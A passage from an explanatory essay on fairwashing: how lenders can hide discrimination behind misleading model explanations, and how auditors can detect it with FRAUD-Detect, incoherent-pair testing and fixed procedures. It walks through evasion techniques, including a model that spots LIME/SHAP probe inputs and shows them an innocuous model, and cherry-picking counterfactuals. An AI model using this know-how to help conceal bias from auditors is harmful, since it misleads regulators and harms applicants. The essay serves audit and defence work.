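A more careful bank could avoid it. Suppose the surrogate approves 25 of the refused foreigners and refuses 25 of the approved citizens. The approval rates become 55% for citizens and 45% for foreigners, so the gap is again 0.10, but the surrogate now agrees with the bank on about 95% of each group. It is still too generous to foreigners and too harsh on citizens. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, proved that any surrogate that misstates the gap must have different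 average errors for the two groups, counting extra approvals as positive and extra refusals as negative. The difference always equals the amount by which the surrogate misstates the gap. Here the averages are +5 percentage points for foreigners and −5 for citizens, so the surrogate understates the gap by 10 points.

*Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) introduces FRAUD-Detect, a detector based on this kind of imbalance. For each group, it calculates how often the surrogate approves people the real model approved, and how often it approves people the real model refused. In the careful bank's surrogate, these rates are 92% and 0% for citizens, and 100% and 8% for foreigners. The detector scores the difference between the groups using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the rates are identical. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the auditor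 treats the surrogate as fairwashed.

The auditor needs only the complainants' data, the decisions they received and the ability to run the surrogate, so the company can keep its real model secret.

Choosing the threshold is difficult because honest surrogates understate unfairness too. If the surrogate's approval rates are the same in both groups, at T for people the real model approved and F for people it refused, then

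$$\text{gap in surrogate}=(T-F)\times\text{gap in real model}.$$

With T at 90% and F at 10%, a real gap of 0.20 appears as 0.16, even though nobody has manipulated anything. Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that, if the real model is unfair, no detector or rule can fully eliminate this understatement.

Under the formula, a surrogate with equal rates in both groups can remove the gap entirely only if T equals F, which would make its decisions unrelated to the bank's. A provider that wants to look perfectly fair therefore has to use a surrogate that errs differently for the two groups. Auditors can measure this difference with FRAUD-Detect.

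### How well the detector works

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested the detector on the Florida criminal records, the census income data and the Portuguese bank's marketing data. Scores generally rose as they made the fairwashing more severe. For decision trees that imitated a random forest on the criminal records, halving the surrogate's unfairness quadrupled the score.

The marketing data gave much weaker results. In one typical combination of models, the average score was 0.033 at the setting the researchers call 5% fairwashing and 0.036 at 50%, both with a standard deviation of about 0.02. No threshold could separate these surrogates reliably. The real models were less unfair on this dataset, so hiding their unfairness left less distortion to detect.

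A provider that knows about the detector can also design a surrogate to pass it. The researchers simulated this by searching for the fairest-looking surrogate whose score stayed below the detector's threshold. One of their real models for the criminal records had a gap of 0.214 between black and white defendants. With a threshold of 0.2, the provider could find a surrogate with no gap. With a threshold of 0.1, the fairest surrogate it could find had a gap of 0.107.

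The researchers describe the detector as robust based on results like the second one, but a provider that can hide half of its unfairness still gains a lot. The stricter threshold of 0.1 would also flag many surrogates that the provider had barely manipulated, since those at the 5% setting had an average score of 0.101 for the same combination of models. Raising the threshold to 0.2 would clear most of these but would also let the provider hide the entire gap. On the income data, the simulated provider's search did not find the fairest surrogate available, so those results may make evasion look harder than it is.

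Errors can also differ between groups for innocent reasons. Balagopalan and colleagues measured the fidelity of ordinary explanation methods on data from finance, healthcare, college admissions and criminal justice, without trying to make any model look fairer. Fidelity differed between groups by up to 7%, and for some disadvantaged groups it was as much as 21% below the average. Rebalancing the training data reduced the differences in some cases but did not remove them.

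In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) looked for causes in simulated data. The differences grew when the training data left out part of the disadvantaged group, when the same features predicted different outcomes in the two groups, and when the model lacked a relevant variable. All three problems are common in real lending data, where a bank may have few records of the people it used to turn away. A high score is therefore a good reason to ask the bank for more information, but it can't show on its own that the bank lied. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude from research on fairwashing that large differences between groups can suggest it, but that any imperfect surrogate will produce some difference.

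FRAUD-Detect also requires the provider to hand over one surrogate that the auditor can run on everybody. It doesn't protect against a bank that prunes a new tree for each letter, because an auditor who collected a thousand of those letters and checked each surrogate against the decision in the same letter would find perfect fidelity in both groups.

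## Does using a standard explanation method prevent deception?

A provider that prunes a new tree for each letter explains a different model from the one it uses to make decisions. A regulator could try to stop this by requiring a bank to run a recognised method, such as LIME or SHAP, on the model that makes its decisions. The bank could then no longer make up a reason, but it would still design the model and could often choose which of several correct explanations to send.

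### A model that recognises artificial inputs

LIME and SHAP both submit artificial inputs to the model and record how its output changes. Many of these inputs look nothing like real applications. LIME may alter a 22-year-old's file to show thirty years in her job, and SHAP may combine her age with a pensioner's employment record. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that a provider can build a model that treats such files differently from real ones.

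The provider needs a biased model f for real people, an innocuous model ψ that uses only features it is happy to name, and a detector that tells real inputs from artificial ones. To build the detector, it alters copies of its own records in the way LIME or SHAP would, and trains a classifier to separate the copies from the originals. The finished model is

$$e(x)=\begin{cases}f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real input}\\ \psi(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks artificial.}\end{cases}$$

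A real applicant gets the biased decision unless the detector mistakes her file for an artificial one. When the bank runs LIME, most of the altered copies of her file go to ψ, so LIME describes ψ. The bank has obeyed the rule, since it ran an approved method on its real model and sent out the result unedited.

Slack and colleagues tried this on three datasets: COMPAS, which contains criminal records from Florida; Communities and Crime, which describes American communities; and German Credit, which covers 1,000 loan applicants. The biased models decided by race in the first two and by gender in the third. The innocuous models used "foils", features meant to appear in the explanations instead of race or gender. In German Credit the foil was the loan rate as a percentage of income, and in the other two it was one or two made-up features added to the data. The resulting explanations looked harmless,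 although the decisions for real people remained biased.

Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack in *Rule of Thumb* to test the new explanation method the paper is named after. They built one set of disguised models to fool LIME and another to fool SHAP. The table shows how often each method ranked race or gender as the most important feature. An accurate method would score 100%, because the biased models based their real decisions on nothing else.

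| Dataset | Foils | LIME | SHAP | Rule of Thumb (model built against LIME / SHAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% / 100% |
| COMPAS | 1 | 0% | 1.9% | 100% / 100% |
| COMPAS | 2 | 0.3% | 35.0% | 100% / 100% |
| Communities and Crime | 1 | 0% | 4.0% | 89.5% / 90.5% |
| Communities and Crime | 2 | 0% | 1.0% | 91.0% / 90.0% |

The attack on SHAP was less thorough than these figures suggest. In Communities and Crime with one foil, SHAP ranked race first in only 4% of cases but placed it among the top three in 54%. The dataset has around a hundred features, so the 54% is very unlikely to be chance. LIME placed race in the top three in only 0.5% of cases. SHAP may be harder to deceive because it combines the person's values with other people's, and some of these combinations look ordinary enough to reach the biased model. Requiring banks to list three reasons instead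 of one would therefore expose some of these disguised models, but mainly if the banks also had to use SHAP.

Bordt and colleagues note that code review could in principle reveal explicit attacks of this kind. A reviewer would find a component that detects artificial applications. The bank might call it a fraud filter, which many banks do need, but the bank would struggle to explain why applications that failed the filter went to a second lending model.

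### Defences against the attack

One defence is to avoid unrealistic inputs. Some versions of SHAP do this by estimating which combinations of features are plausible, and others use a model of how the features cause one another. Rawal and colleagues object that producing either the estimate or the causal model is harder than building the original classifier, so these versions are often impractical.

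Another defence is to look for conditional anomalies, which are outputs that are unusual for the inputs that produced them. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2023) describes a detector that compares each input with its nearest neighbours, so it could flag a model that refuses a real applicant but approves an almost identical artificial one. The paper's CAD-Detect algorithm checks for the attack, and CAD-Defend tries to counter it. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a further defence against the same attack.

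These tools could help an auditor who runs LIME or SHAP through the bank's API. They help an applicant much less, because the bank runs the explanation method and would also have to run the defence.

Rule of Thumb needs no artificial inputs. It takes real inputs and the decisions the model gave them, and learns how far each feature value helps to predict the decision. For every subset J of the features, it tries to make

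$$C(x)\approx F\Big(G+\sum_{j\in J} f_j(x_j)\Big).$$

G is the starting estimate when nothing is known about a person. The term f_j(x_j) is the adjustment for the value of feature j, and F turns the total into a probability. During training, the software hides features at random so that the adjustments have to work whichever features are known. The feature with the largest adjustment, up or down, counts as the most important for that person.

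This explains the results in the table. Rule of Thumb submits no altered files, so it works almost entirely from the biased model's decisions. But Rawal and colleagues built the disguised models to deceive LIME and SHAP. A provider that expected Rule of Thumb would disguise its model differently.

A bank could use gender in a way that Rule of Thumb's formula does not show. Suppose it lends to men who earn more than €50,000 and to women who earn €50,000 or less. Half of its applicants are men, and half of each sex earn more than €50,000. Gender then affects every decision, yet neither gender alone nor income alone helps predict the decision. Rule of Thumb adds up separate adjustments for each feature, so the best it can do is set both to zero. Few banks would want this rule, because it approves men and women at the same rate. A bank that wanted to favour men overall would find it much harder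 to hide this from Rule of Thumb, at least if the other features did not predict gender.

Rule of Thumb can also assign importance to a feature that the model never used. If a bank bases its decisions on postcode, and race helps to predict postcode, then race will help to predict the bank's decisions. Rawal and colleagues see an advantage in being able to include features the model never received, and doing so could help to uncover proxies. However, a high score for race is then weaker evidence against the bank than it looks.

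New attacks on SHAP continue to appear. *The Unseen Hand* (Khan and Khan, 2026) describes further ways to lower the importance SHAP attributes to protected features.

### Correct explanations that disagree

If a bank's real model already allows several correct explanations, the bank doesn't need a disguised one to deceive people. Bordt and colleagues trained a model on the census income data, and it was right 87% of the time. They explained its prediction for one person with two versions of SHAP, LIME, and a method based on DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals. Although nobody had tampered with the model or the methods, one version of SHAP gave a large role to the person's age, while the DiCE method gave the largest role to capital gains.

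In further examples, Bordt and colleagues found that SHAP and LIME gave very similar explanations for some people and completely different ones for others. A dishonest bank therefore has more choice of explanation for some applicants than for others.

Requiring all banks to use SHAP would not remove this freedom, because somebody has to choose the reference group that SHAP compares each applicant with. Bordt and colleagues built a small artificial dataset with two population groups. Changing the reference group from one of these groups to the whole population moved almost all the importance from one feature to another.

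The bank that lends to citizens earning at least £25,000 and foreigners earning at least £45,000 shows how this happens. Suppose half the population are citizens and that, in both groups, 80% of people earn at least £25,000 and 40% earn at least £45,000. The bank refuses a foreigner who earns £30,000.

If the reference group is the whole population, the average approval rate is 60%. Knowing only her income lowers the expected rate to 50%, since half the people on £30,000 are citizens and get the loan. Knowing only that she is a foreigner lowers it to 40%. Knowing both lowers it to zero. Averaging over the two possible orders gives

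$$\text{income}=\frac{0.10+0.40}{2}=0.25,\qquad \text{citizenship}=\frac{0.20+0.50}{2}=0.35.$$

Citizenship was the larger factor. But if the bank compares her only with other foreigners, the average approval rate is 40%, and her citizenship makes no difference because everyone in the group is a foreigner. Her income now accounts for the full 0.40 and citizenship for zero. Both calculations apply SHAP correctly to the real model. The second can sound fairer because it compares her with "similar applicants".

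Counterfactual explanations give the provider even more choice. On the German Credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. A bank that wanted to keep gender out of its letters would only need one that didn't change gender.

### What counts as cherry-picking

With so many true explanations available, an auditor needs some basis for objecting to the one the bank sent. Hinns and colleagues supply it by comparing the bank's choice with its own stated criterion. They begin with all the counterfactuals that the bank's models and methods produce for a person. A utility function scores each one, for example by how few features it changes, and a fixed rule breaks any ties. This puts the explanations in a strict order, and an explanation e is cherry-picked if

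$$\text{rank}(e)>1.$$

A bank that prefers explanations with the fewest changes must therefore send the one with the fewest changes.

In their worked example, a bank has refused a loan to a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job. The bank's software finds five sets of changes that would have led to approval. The table ranks them first by number of features changed and then by distance.

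| | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Rank | Distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €28,000 | M | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1 | 1.044 | 2 |
| 2 | €30,000 | F | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 2 | 1.500 | 4 |
| 3 | €26,000 | F | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 3 | 1.025 | 1 |
| 4 | €35,000 | M | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 4 | 1.470 | 3 |
| 5 | €30,000 | M | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 5 | 1.803 | 5 |

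If the bank's criterion is the fewest changes, it must send the first explanation and tell her that she would have got the loan if she were a man earning €28,000. If it sends the third instead, she learns that she would have been approved if she were a year older, had a permanent job and earned €1,000 more. This is true and may be useful to her, but the bank has cherry-picked it.

The bank can hide this by changing its criterion after it has seen the list. It announces that it always sends the closest counterfactual. It scales income and age so that each runs from 0 to 1 across the table, counts a change of gender or job as 1, and calculates the straight-line distance. The third explanation now comes first, with a distance of 1.025 against 1.044 for the next closest. Hinns and colleagues call this concealment "omittance". Distance is a standard criterion, so the announcement would not look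 odd to an auditor.

The margin also depends on how the bank measures distance, a choice few auditors would question. If the bank added up the scaled changes instead of taking the straight-line distance, the first and third explanations would tie at 1.3, and the tie-breaking rule would determine whether the letter mentioned gender.

The definition can miss discrimination because it measures a bank only against the bank's own criterion. Hinns and colleagues assume that this criterion is sound but don't say what would make it fair. Under this definition, a bank whose written policy was "send the closest counterfactual that does not change gender" would not be cherry-picking when it sent the third explanation. It could even defend the policy as considerate, since few applicants want to hear that the decision would have been different if they were men.

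### What auditors can detect

Hinns and colleagues consider three levels of access. With full procedural access, the bank gives the auditor its declared models, methods and criterion, along with the code and the random seeds (the numbers that make a randomised program repeatable). With partial access, the auditor gets some of this but not all. With explanation-only access, the auditor has only the explanations, as when a group of applicants pool their letters.

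In a test of full access on the census income data, an imaginary provider, Bob, ran DiCE with ten different seeds to get ten counterfactuals to choose from for each person. He secretly avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When he claimed to choose by distance, the auditor could rerun his code and see that closer counterfactuals had been available.

When Bob claimed to choose counterfactuals by the number of features changed, he passed an audit of ten people with no discrepancies. DiCE often finds several counterfactuals that change the same number of features, so he could usually avoid the sensitive ones without breaking the rule. Among the first 100 people, his choice broke the rule in eight cases. An auditor who checked ten of those 100 at random would miss all eight about 42% of the time, and one who checked thirty would miss them about 5% of the time. A larger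 audit would therefore solve most of the problem in Bob's case, but it would not help against a provider that tried several criteria in private and declared the one that fitted every explanation it had sent.

Manipulation is harder to detect with partial access because random variation in explanations can look like manipulation. The version of DiCE in these experiments replaces one randomly chosen feature with a value from another person's record. If no such change reverses the decision, it tries two features, then three, and so on. A different random seed can produce a completely different explanation.

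The researchers ran the program with 50 seeds for training the model and 50 for generating counterfactuals. They did each run twice, once allowing every feature to change and once excluding the sensitive features, for a total of 200 runs on the same 500 people. In 25 of the 100 matched pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average, even though it had fewer features to work with. Excluding some features can keep a random search from making pointless changes, so a provider that hides gender may produce explanations that score better than an honest provider's. Distance and the realism of the suggested changes also varied with the seed, and switching between versions of DiCE made more difference than changing the seed within one version.

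Hinns and colleagues conclude that cherry-picked explanations are statistically indistinguishable from ordinary ones. Their result on the number of changes doesn't fully support this. An auditor who saw both runs in a pair and identified the one with more changes as cherry-picked would be right about three times in four. That is better than guessing but much too unreliable to support an accusation, and a real auditor would see only the run the provider chose to release.

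The experiments also measure only the quality of the explanations, not their content. An auditor with 500 explanations could count how many mention sex. If none did, but the declared program regularly produced some that did, the provider could hardly blame an unlucky seed. Its best answer would be that it leaves out sex because applicants can't change it, and the dispute would then be about whether that policy is acceptable.

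Hinns and colleagues show that an auditor who sees only explanations cannot detect deception without knowing something about the model, the method or the criterion. If any model and any method are allowed, some combination of them could have produced any given explanation, and the auditor can never rule out that the provider withheld a better explanation.

Knowing the type of model can help expose deception. Hinns and colleagues use a rule like the one that lends to men who earn more than €50,000 and to women who earn less. With counterfactual explanations, the bank would tell some men to earn more and some women to earn less. A linear model couldn't produce both explanations, because it gives income the same weight for everybody. If the bank had claimed to use a linear model, the two explanations together would prove it had misdescribed its procedure. Retail banks have long used linear scorecards,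 but mostly by convention, so an auditor can't assume that a particular bank uses one.

### Fixing the procedure in advance

Hinns and colleagues conclude that auditors should put less effort into detecting cherry-picking and that regulators should do more to prevent it. Under their proposal, providers would disclose every setting and seed. They would also state their computing budget as a number of model evaluations, because a time limit gives different results on different machines. Where randomness is unavoidable, a policy would fix the seeds in advance or require the provider to combine results from several seeds. For high-stakes fields such as banking, regulators would set common standards for the criterion, the explanation method, the type of model and the features that a counterfactual may change.

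In the loan example, a standard set before the woman applied would have prevented the deception. If it had required the explanation with the fewest changes, the bank could not have switched to choosing by distance after seeing the list. But a bank that writes its own standard can test twenty procedures privately and declare the one that never mentions gender. An auditor who reruns the declared procedure will get the same explanations the bank sent, but can't tell that the bank tested nineteen others. A cryptographic proof that the bank ran the declared procedure correctly wouldn't show this either.

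A common standard would also have to cover the choice of model. Bordt and colleagues trained two models on the German Credit data, with accuracies of 76% and 74%. For a typical applicant who got the same decision from both, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the first model also worked for the second. On a set of diabetes records, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP's explanations of the same prediction could be quite different for each model. A bank bound to one explanation method and one criterion could still train several equally accurate models and keep the one with the most convenient explanations. Bordt and colleagues doubt that an examiner could show such a choice to be improper, since there is rarely a single correct way to train a model.

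A fixed procedure also does not guarantee that the explanation reveals anything, because a standard that requires the fewest changes may still produce letters that mention only income.

Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that an examiner who can check explanations should ignore them. To check that an explanation matches the model, the examiner must be allowed to query the model, and she can then test its decisions directly. In the loan example, she could submit the woman's file twice with an income of €28,000, once as a woman and once as a man. If the bank refused the first and approved the second, she would know that it used gender, whichever counterfactual it had sent.

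## How many decisions must an observer compare to catch the lie?

An examiner who submits the same loan application twice, once as a woman and once as a man, is looking for what Le Merrer and Trédan call an incoherent pair. Two inputs form an incoherent pair if they have the same legitimate features but receive different decisions:

$$x_l^1=x_l^2\quad\text{and}\quad C(x^1)\neq C(x^2).$$

At the bank with income thresholds of £25,000 for citizens and £45,000 for foreigners, a citizen and a foreigner who both earn £30,000 are an incoherent pair.

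### Why a pair always exists

Suppose a bank's classifier has no incoherent pairs. Take any value of the discriminatory feature, say "citizen", and list the decision that citizens receive for each combination of legitimate features. This list is a classifier that uses only legitimate features. With no incoherent pairs, a foreigner always gets the same decision as a citizen with the same legitimate features, so the list matches the bank's classifier for everybody. The bank's classifier is therefore legitimate. Hence every discriminatory classifier has at least one incoherent pair.

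A legitimate classifier by definition has no incoherent pairs, so an observer who finds one has proved that the model uses a discriminatory feature.

The observer has not yet proved that the provider lied. A bank that openly told foreigners that they faced a higher threshold would produce the same pair. Le Merrer and Trédan treat a pair as proof of a public relations attack because, in their model, a provider that uses discriminatory features always hides them. Without that assumption, the observer also needs an explanation that the pair contradicts.

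An observer who submits every possible input is certain to find a pair if one exists, but she can't be sure that none exists until she has tried them all. Even if she has tried every input except one and all the decisions fit a legitimate rule, the provider might still break the rule for the one she left out. The datasets used in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) allow between 9.2 million and 4.13 quadrillion different inputs, and the largest has only 19 features. At a thousand queries a second, trying all of its inputs would take about 131,000 years.

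The test is therefore much better at exposing a dishonest provider than at clearing an honest one. One incoherent pair proves that the provider lied, but even after a thousand coherent pairs, the next could be incoherent. An honest bank can only hope that, after enough coherent pairs, the observer can put a convincing limit on how often the bank could be discriminating.

### The German Credit experiment

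Le Merrer and Trédan measured how often pairs occur in practice, using a version of the German Credit dataset with 24 features. The loans date from 1973 to 1975, and 700 customers repaid while 300 did not, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected edition of the data. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) points out that the bank had already granted every customer a loan. A model trained on this data predicts who will repay, not whom the bank would approve.

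The researchers trained 30 small neural networks to classify customers as good or bad risks. The networks averaged about 77% accuracy, compared with 70% for a rule that calls everyone a good risk. Four features counted as discriminatory: employment, age, whether the customer was a foreign worker, and a combined feature for sex and marital status. The experiment involved no explanations, because an observer can recognise an incoherent pair from the decisions alone.

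In one version, the researchers picked one of 50 customers who were not in the network's training data, chose one of the four features at random and gave it a random value. Age, for example, could be anything from 18 to 100. They did this 500 times for each network, and the decision changed in 8.09% of the 15,000 tries. Some resulting profiles were odd enough that a real provider might recognise them as tests.

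A more realistic version of the experiment replaced each customer's discriminatory features with those of each of the other 49 customers in the group in turn, giving 50 × 49 = 2,450 swaps per network. Swapping all four features at once changed the decision in 4.25% of cases, and swapping a single feature changed it less often.

These rates determine how many pairs an observer needs. If each pair has a probability p of being incoherent, and the pairs are independent, the probability that all of N pairs look coherent is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to δ, the risk of a miss that the observer will accept, gives

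$$N=\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

The table compares this formula's results with the numbers Le Merrer and Trédan printed, both for 99% confidence (δ = 0.01).

| Feature swapped | Incoherent pairs | Pairs needed for 99% | Pairs needed for 99.9% | Printed in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 | 368 | 490 |
| Sex/marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 | 2,555 | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 | 490 | 368 |
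| Foreign worker | 2.27% | 201 | 301 | 301 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 | 160 | 160 |

The printed numbers match 99.9% confidence rather than 99%, and those for employment and age are swapped. The confidence error makes detection look harder than it was in the experiment, since 99% confidence requires only two-thirds as many pairs. Even the corrected numbers are far more than one loan applicant could submit, though a determined auditor could submit that many.

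An observer who faces a discriminatory provider will usually finish sooner, because she can stop at the first incoherent pair. If 4.25% of pairs are incoherent, this takes 24 pairs on average. She needs all 107 pairs only if she keeps finding no incoherent ones and has to decide when to stop. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) applies a similar idea to comparisons between groups, where an auditor examines one decision at a time to reach a reliable verdict in as few queries as possible.

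The 99% also depends on the rate the observer assumes. If she checks 107 pairs and finds nothing, she has good evidence against a rate of 4.25% or more, but the provider may be discriminating less often. After 1,000 coherent pairs, she can rule out only rates above 0.46%. At a bank with a million applicants, a lower rate could still affect thousands of people.

Measuring the rate takes more work than finding one pair. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) introduced Themis, a program that estimates the share of inputs for which changing a chosen feature changes the decision. It tries random inputs until the margin of error is as small as the user wants. If the true share were 4.25%, measuring it to within one percentage point at 99% confidence would take about 2,700 random inputs, each with at least one altered copy.

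### Why the average rate is misleading

The rates in the table are averages over 30 networks, but an observer deals with one provider at a time, and the networks differed a great deal. With all four features swapped, the average rate was 4.25% and the standard deviation was 3.13 percentage points.

Suppose that half the networks had a rate of 1.12% and half had a rate of 7.38%, which gives the same average and standard deviation. An observer who checked 107 pairs would almost certainly catch a network with the higher rate, but would miss one with the lower rate 30% of the time. Overall she would miss 15% of the networks, not 1%. To bring this down to 1%, she would need 348 pairs.

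The same thing happens whenever rates vary. Extra pairs make little difference for networks with high rates, which are already easy to catch, but networks with low rates become much easier to miss. The average risk of a miss is therefore higher than the formula gives for the average rate, so the numbers in the table are too low for an observer who doesn't know which kind of network she is facing.

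In one example run from Le Merrer's *The bouncer problem (code for experiments)*, swapping all four features changed the decision in 64 of 2,450 cases (2.6%). An observer would need to compare 174 pairs to catch this network with 99% confidence, and an observer who compared 107 would miss it about 6% of the time.

The variation was proportionally largest for sex and marital status, where the standard deviation of 0.51 points was nearly twice the average of 0.27%. Probably a few networks had many such pairs and most had almost none. This feature is also a poor test of sex discrimination. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, single men share a code with women who are not single, so nobody can recover a customer's sex from it. The low average therefore doesn't show that the networks would have treated men and women alike if the data had identified each customer's sex.

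### Choosing better pairs

Much of the difficulty in the experiment came from swapping features at random. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports 963 foreign workers and 37 other people in German Credit. That mix is implausible for a German bank, and the UCI Machine Learning Repository warns of severe errors in the original coding. Whether or not the two labels are reversed, two customers picked at random differ on this feature only about 7% of the time. In the other 93% of swaps, the researchers submitted the same profile twice.

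A rate of 2.27% across all swaps therefore suggests that the decision changed in roughly a third of the cases where the feature changed. An observer who always changed the feature would need about 13 pairs instead of 201. *Walk a Mile in Their Shoes* (2022) reports a similarly large effect in the same data, using random forests. About 69% of the foreign workers had good credit ratings, but 84% would have had them as citizens with the same characteristics.

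Choosing people close to the threshold between approval and refusal also helps. At the bank in our example, changing an applicant's citizenship affects the decision if they earn £30,000, but not if they earn £10,000 or £100,000. If 40% of applicants earn between £25,000 and £45,000, an observer who picks applicants at random needs ten pairs for 99% confidence. If she suspects where the two thresholds lie, one pair may be enough. An observer who makes 49 changes to the file of one very rich applicant may learn almost nothing, because the pairs are not independent.

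Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, found that ignoring the decision threshold can badly mislead an auditor. He tested a measure based on how much of a score came from protected features such as sex, race and age. It scored 0.265 at identifying the decisions that those features had changed, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Barach's explanation is that protected features can account for much of a candidate's score without affecting the outcome if the candidate is far below the threshold, while a small contribution can decide a borderline case.

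His own method compares scores before and after replacing the protected features, which suggests a shortcut for observers. If a provider reveals scores as well as decisions, an observer can compare two applications that differ only in citizenship. If their scores differ, the model uses citizenship, even if the bank refuses both.

Software can also search for pairs. The program in *Latent Imitator* (2023) generates realistic artificial profiles near the threshold and changes a protected feature in each. In one hour, it found 261,504 profiles for which changing age reversed the decision of a neural network trained on German Credit data. Such profiles were easy to find because the network had memorised its small training set, and for 42% of random profiles at least one other age would have changed the decision.

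But the program starts by having the model classify a million artificial profiles, and generating them requires data like the model's training data. Du and Chen improved existing search programs in 93% of 1,296 test cases by looking for features that interact with the protected one, but they also relied on the training data. These methods suit a developer, or an auditor with the provider's cooperation, but not a customer, who has neither the data nor permission to send a million queries.

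Customers who can only compare their real letters have to wait until two of them share the same legitimate features. Suppose there are ten such features with four equally common values each, which gives about a million combinations. If 1,000 customers pooled their letters, the expected number of matching pairs would be less than one. About 15,000 customers would be expected to produce 107 matches, but some of those pairs would also match on the discriminatory features and so reveal nothing. Real customers resemble one another more than this, so matches would be more common, but customers would have to share details such as their savings and employment to find them.

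Covering every combination would take far more customers. Le Merrer and Trédan compare it to collecting a full set of coupons when each one arrives at random. With n combinations, this takes on the order of n ln n customers, or about 14.5 million in this example.

### From a gap between groups to a number of pairs

Observers often know or can estimate the gap between two groups' success rates. Le Merrer and Trédan derived a formula that relates this gap to the chance of finding a pair.

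Take a random application and submit it twice, once as a foreigner and once as a citizen. Let A be the event that the foreigner's version succeeds and B the event that the citizen's version succeeds. The disparate impact ratio is α = P(A)/P(B). The pair is incoherent if exactly one version succeeds, so

$$\begin{aligned}P(\text{IP})&=P(A)+P(B)-2P(A\cap B)\\&=P(B)\,\big(1+\alpha-2\alpha P(B\mid A)\big).\end{aligned}$$

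The second line follows because P(A) = αP(B) and P(A∩B) = P(A)P(B|A).

Suppose the bank approves 50% of applications when they come from citizens and 40% when they come from foreigners. Then α is 0.8, the borderline under the four-fifths rule, an American guideline that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. Suppose also that every application approved for a foreigner would be approved for a citizen, so that P(B|A) = 1. The formula gives 0.5 × (1 + 0.8 − 1.6) = 0.10. One pair in ten is therefore incoherent, and an observer needs to compare 44 pairs to be 99% confident of finding at least one.

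The true rate can't be lower than 10% at these approval rates, because P(B|A) can't exceed 1. Galhotra and colleagues prove a version of this bound for any set of features. If some applications succeed only when they come from foreigners, incoherent pairs are more common and the observer needs fewer tries.

This makes pairs useful when comparing approval rates reveals nothing. Men and women have the same approval rate at the bank that lends to men who earn more than €50,000 and to women who don't, so α is 1. But no application would be approved both as a man's and as a woman's, so P(B|A) is 0, the formula gives a rate of 100%, and a single pair is enough to expose the bank.

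Selective providers are harder to catch. If a bank approves only 5% of applications from citizens and 4% from foreigners, α is still 0.8, but the rate of incoherent pairs may be as low as 1%. The observer would then need 459 pairs, most of which would end in two refusals.

The formula's α comes from comparing the same applications with one feature changed. A bank's published approval rates compare different people, so an observer shouldn't put them into the formula. If foreigners earn less on average, a bank that looks only at income will approve fewer of them without producing any incoherent pairs. A large published gap is a good reason to start testing, but the observer can't use it to work out how many pairs she will need.

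### When a pair proves less than it seems

The proof assumes the observer can see every legitimate feature, but real providers may use many that she can't. Le Merrer and Trédan mention a study that found up to 893 features in Facebook's advertising system. If two customers look identical to the observer but get different decisions, the provider can attribute the difference to something in its records that only one of them has. Submitting the same form twice rules out differences in the observer's answers, but not in information the provider adds from elsewhere, such as a credit record.

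An observer can mistake random decisions for the use of an illegitimate feature. Suppose a bank uses only legitimate features but reverses 1% of its decisions at random, perhaps to learn how refused applicants would have behaved. Two identical applications would then receive different decisions 1.98% of the time, slightly more often than swapping employment changed the decision in the German Credit experiment. To tell the two apart, an observer should also submit exact duplicates and check whether pairs that differ in the feature disagree more often than the duplicates do.

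Duplicate applications can even reveal discrimination that consists of deciding one group's applications at random. Galhotra and colleagues imagine a bank that lends to the 30% of green applicants with the most savings and to a random 30% of purple applicants. The approval rates are equal. But if the bank makes a new random draw for each application, pairs of duplicates from purple applicants will receive different decisions 42% of the time, while pairs from green applicants never will.

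A provider may also update its model between two queries. If a bank refuses a foreigner on Monday and approves an otherwise identical citizen on Friday, it may have relaxed its rules for everyone in between. The observer can check by resubmitting the foreigner's application after the citizen's. If the bank refuses it again, an update is an unlikely explanation.

Proxies can prevent pairs from appearing, though they don't produce misleading ones. Galhotra and colleagues recount that in 2016 Amazon's software excluded minority neighbourhoods in several American cities from free same-day delivery, although it did not explicitly consider race. An observer who changed only a customer's race would have seen no difference in the decision. If she had changed the address too, the decision might have been different, but Amazon could have attributed the difference to the address.

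Barach's method tries to deal with this by replacing known proxies along with the protected features. He acknowledges that the test misses any proxy not on its list. When he corrected the decisions his method flagged, the gap between groups shrank but did not disappear, because supposedly neutral features such as education still carried some information about the protected ones.

### Bouncers, landlords and employers

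Anti-discrimination groups used pairs of people to test for bias long before anyone tested software this way. They send two people who are similar except for, say, their skin colour to the same nightclub or landlord and compare the responses. Le Merrer and Trédan describe this as the classic way to test a bouncer.

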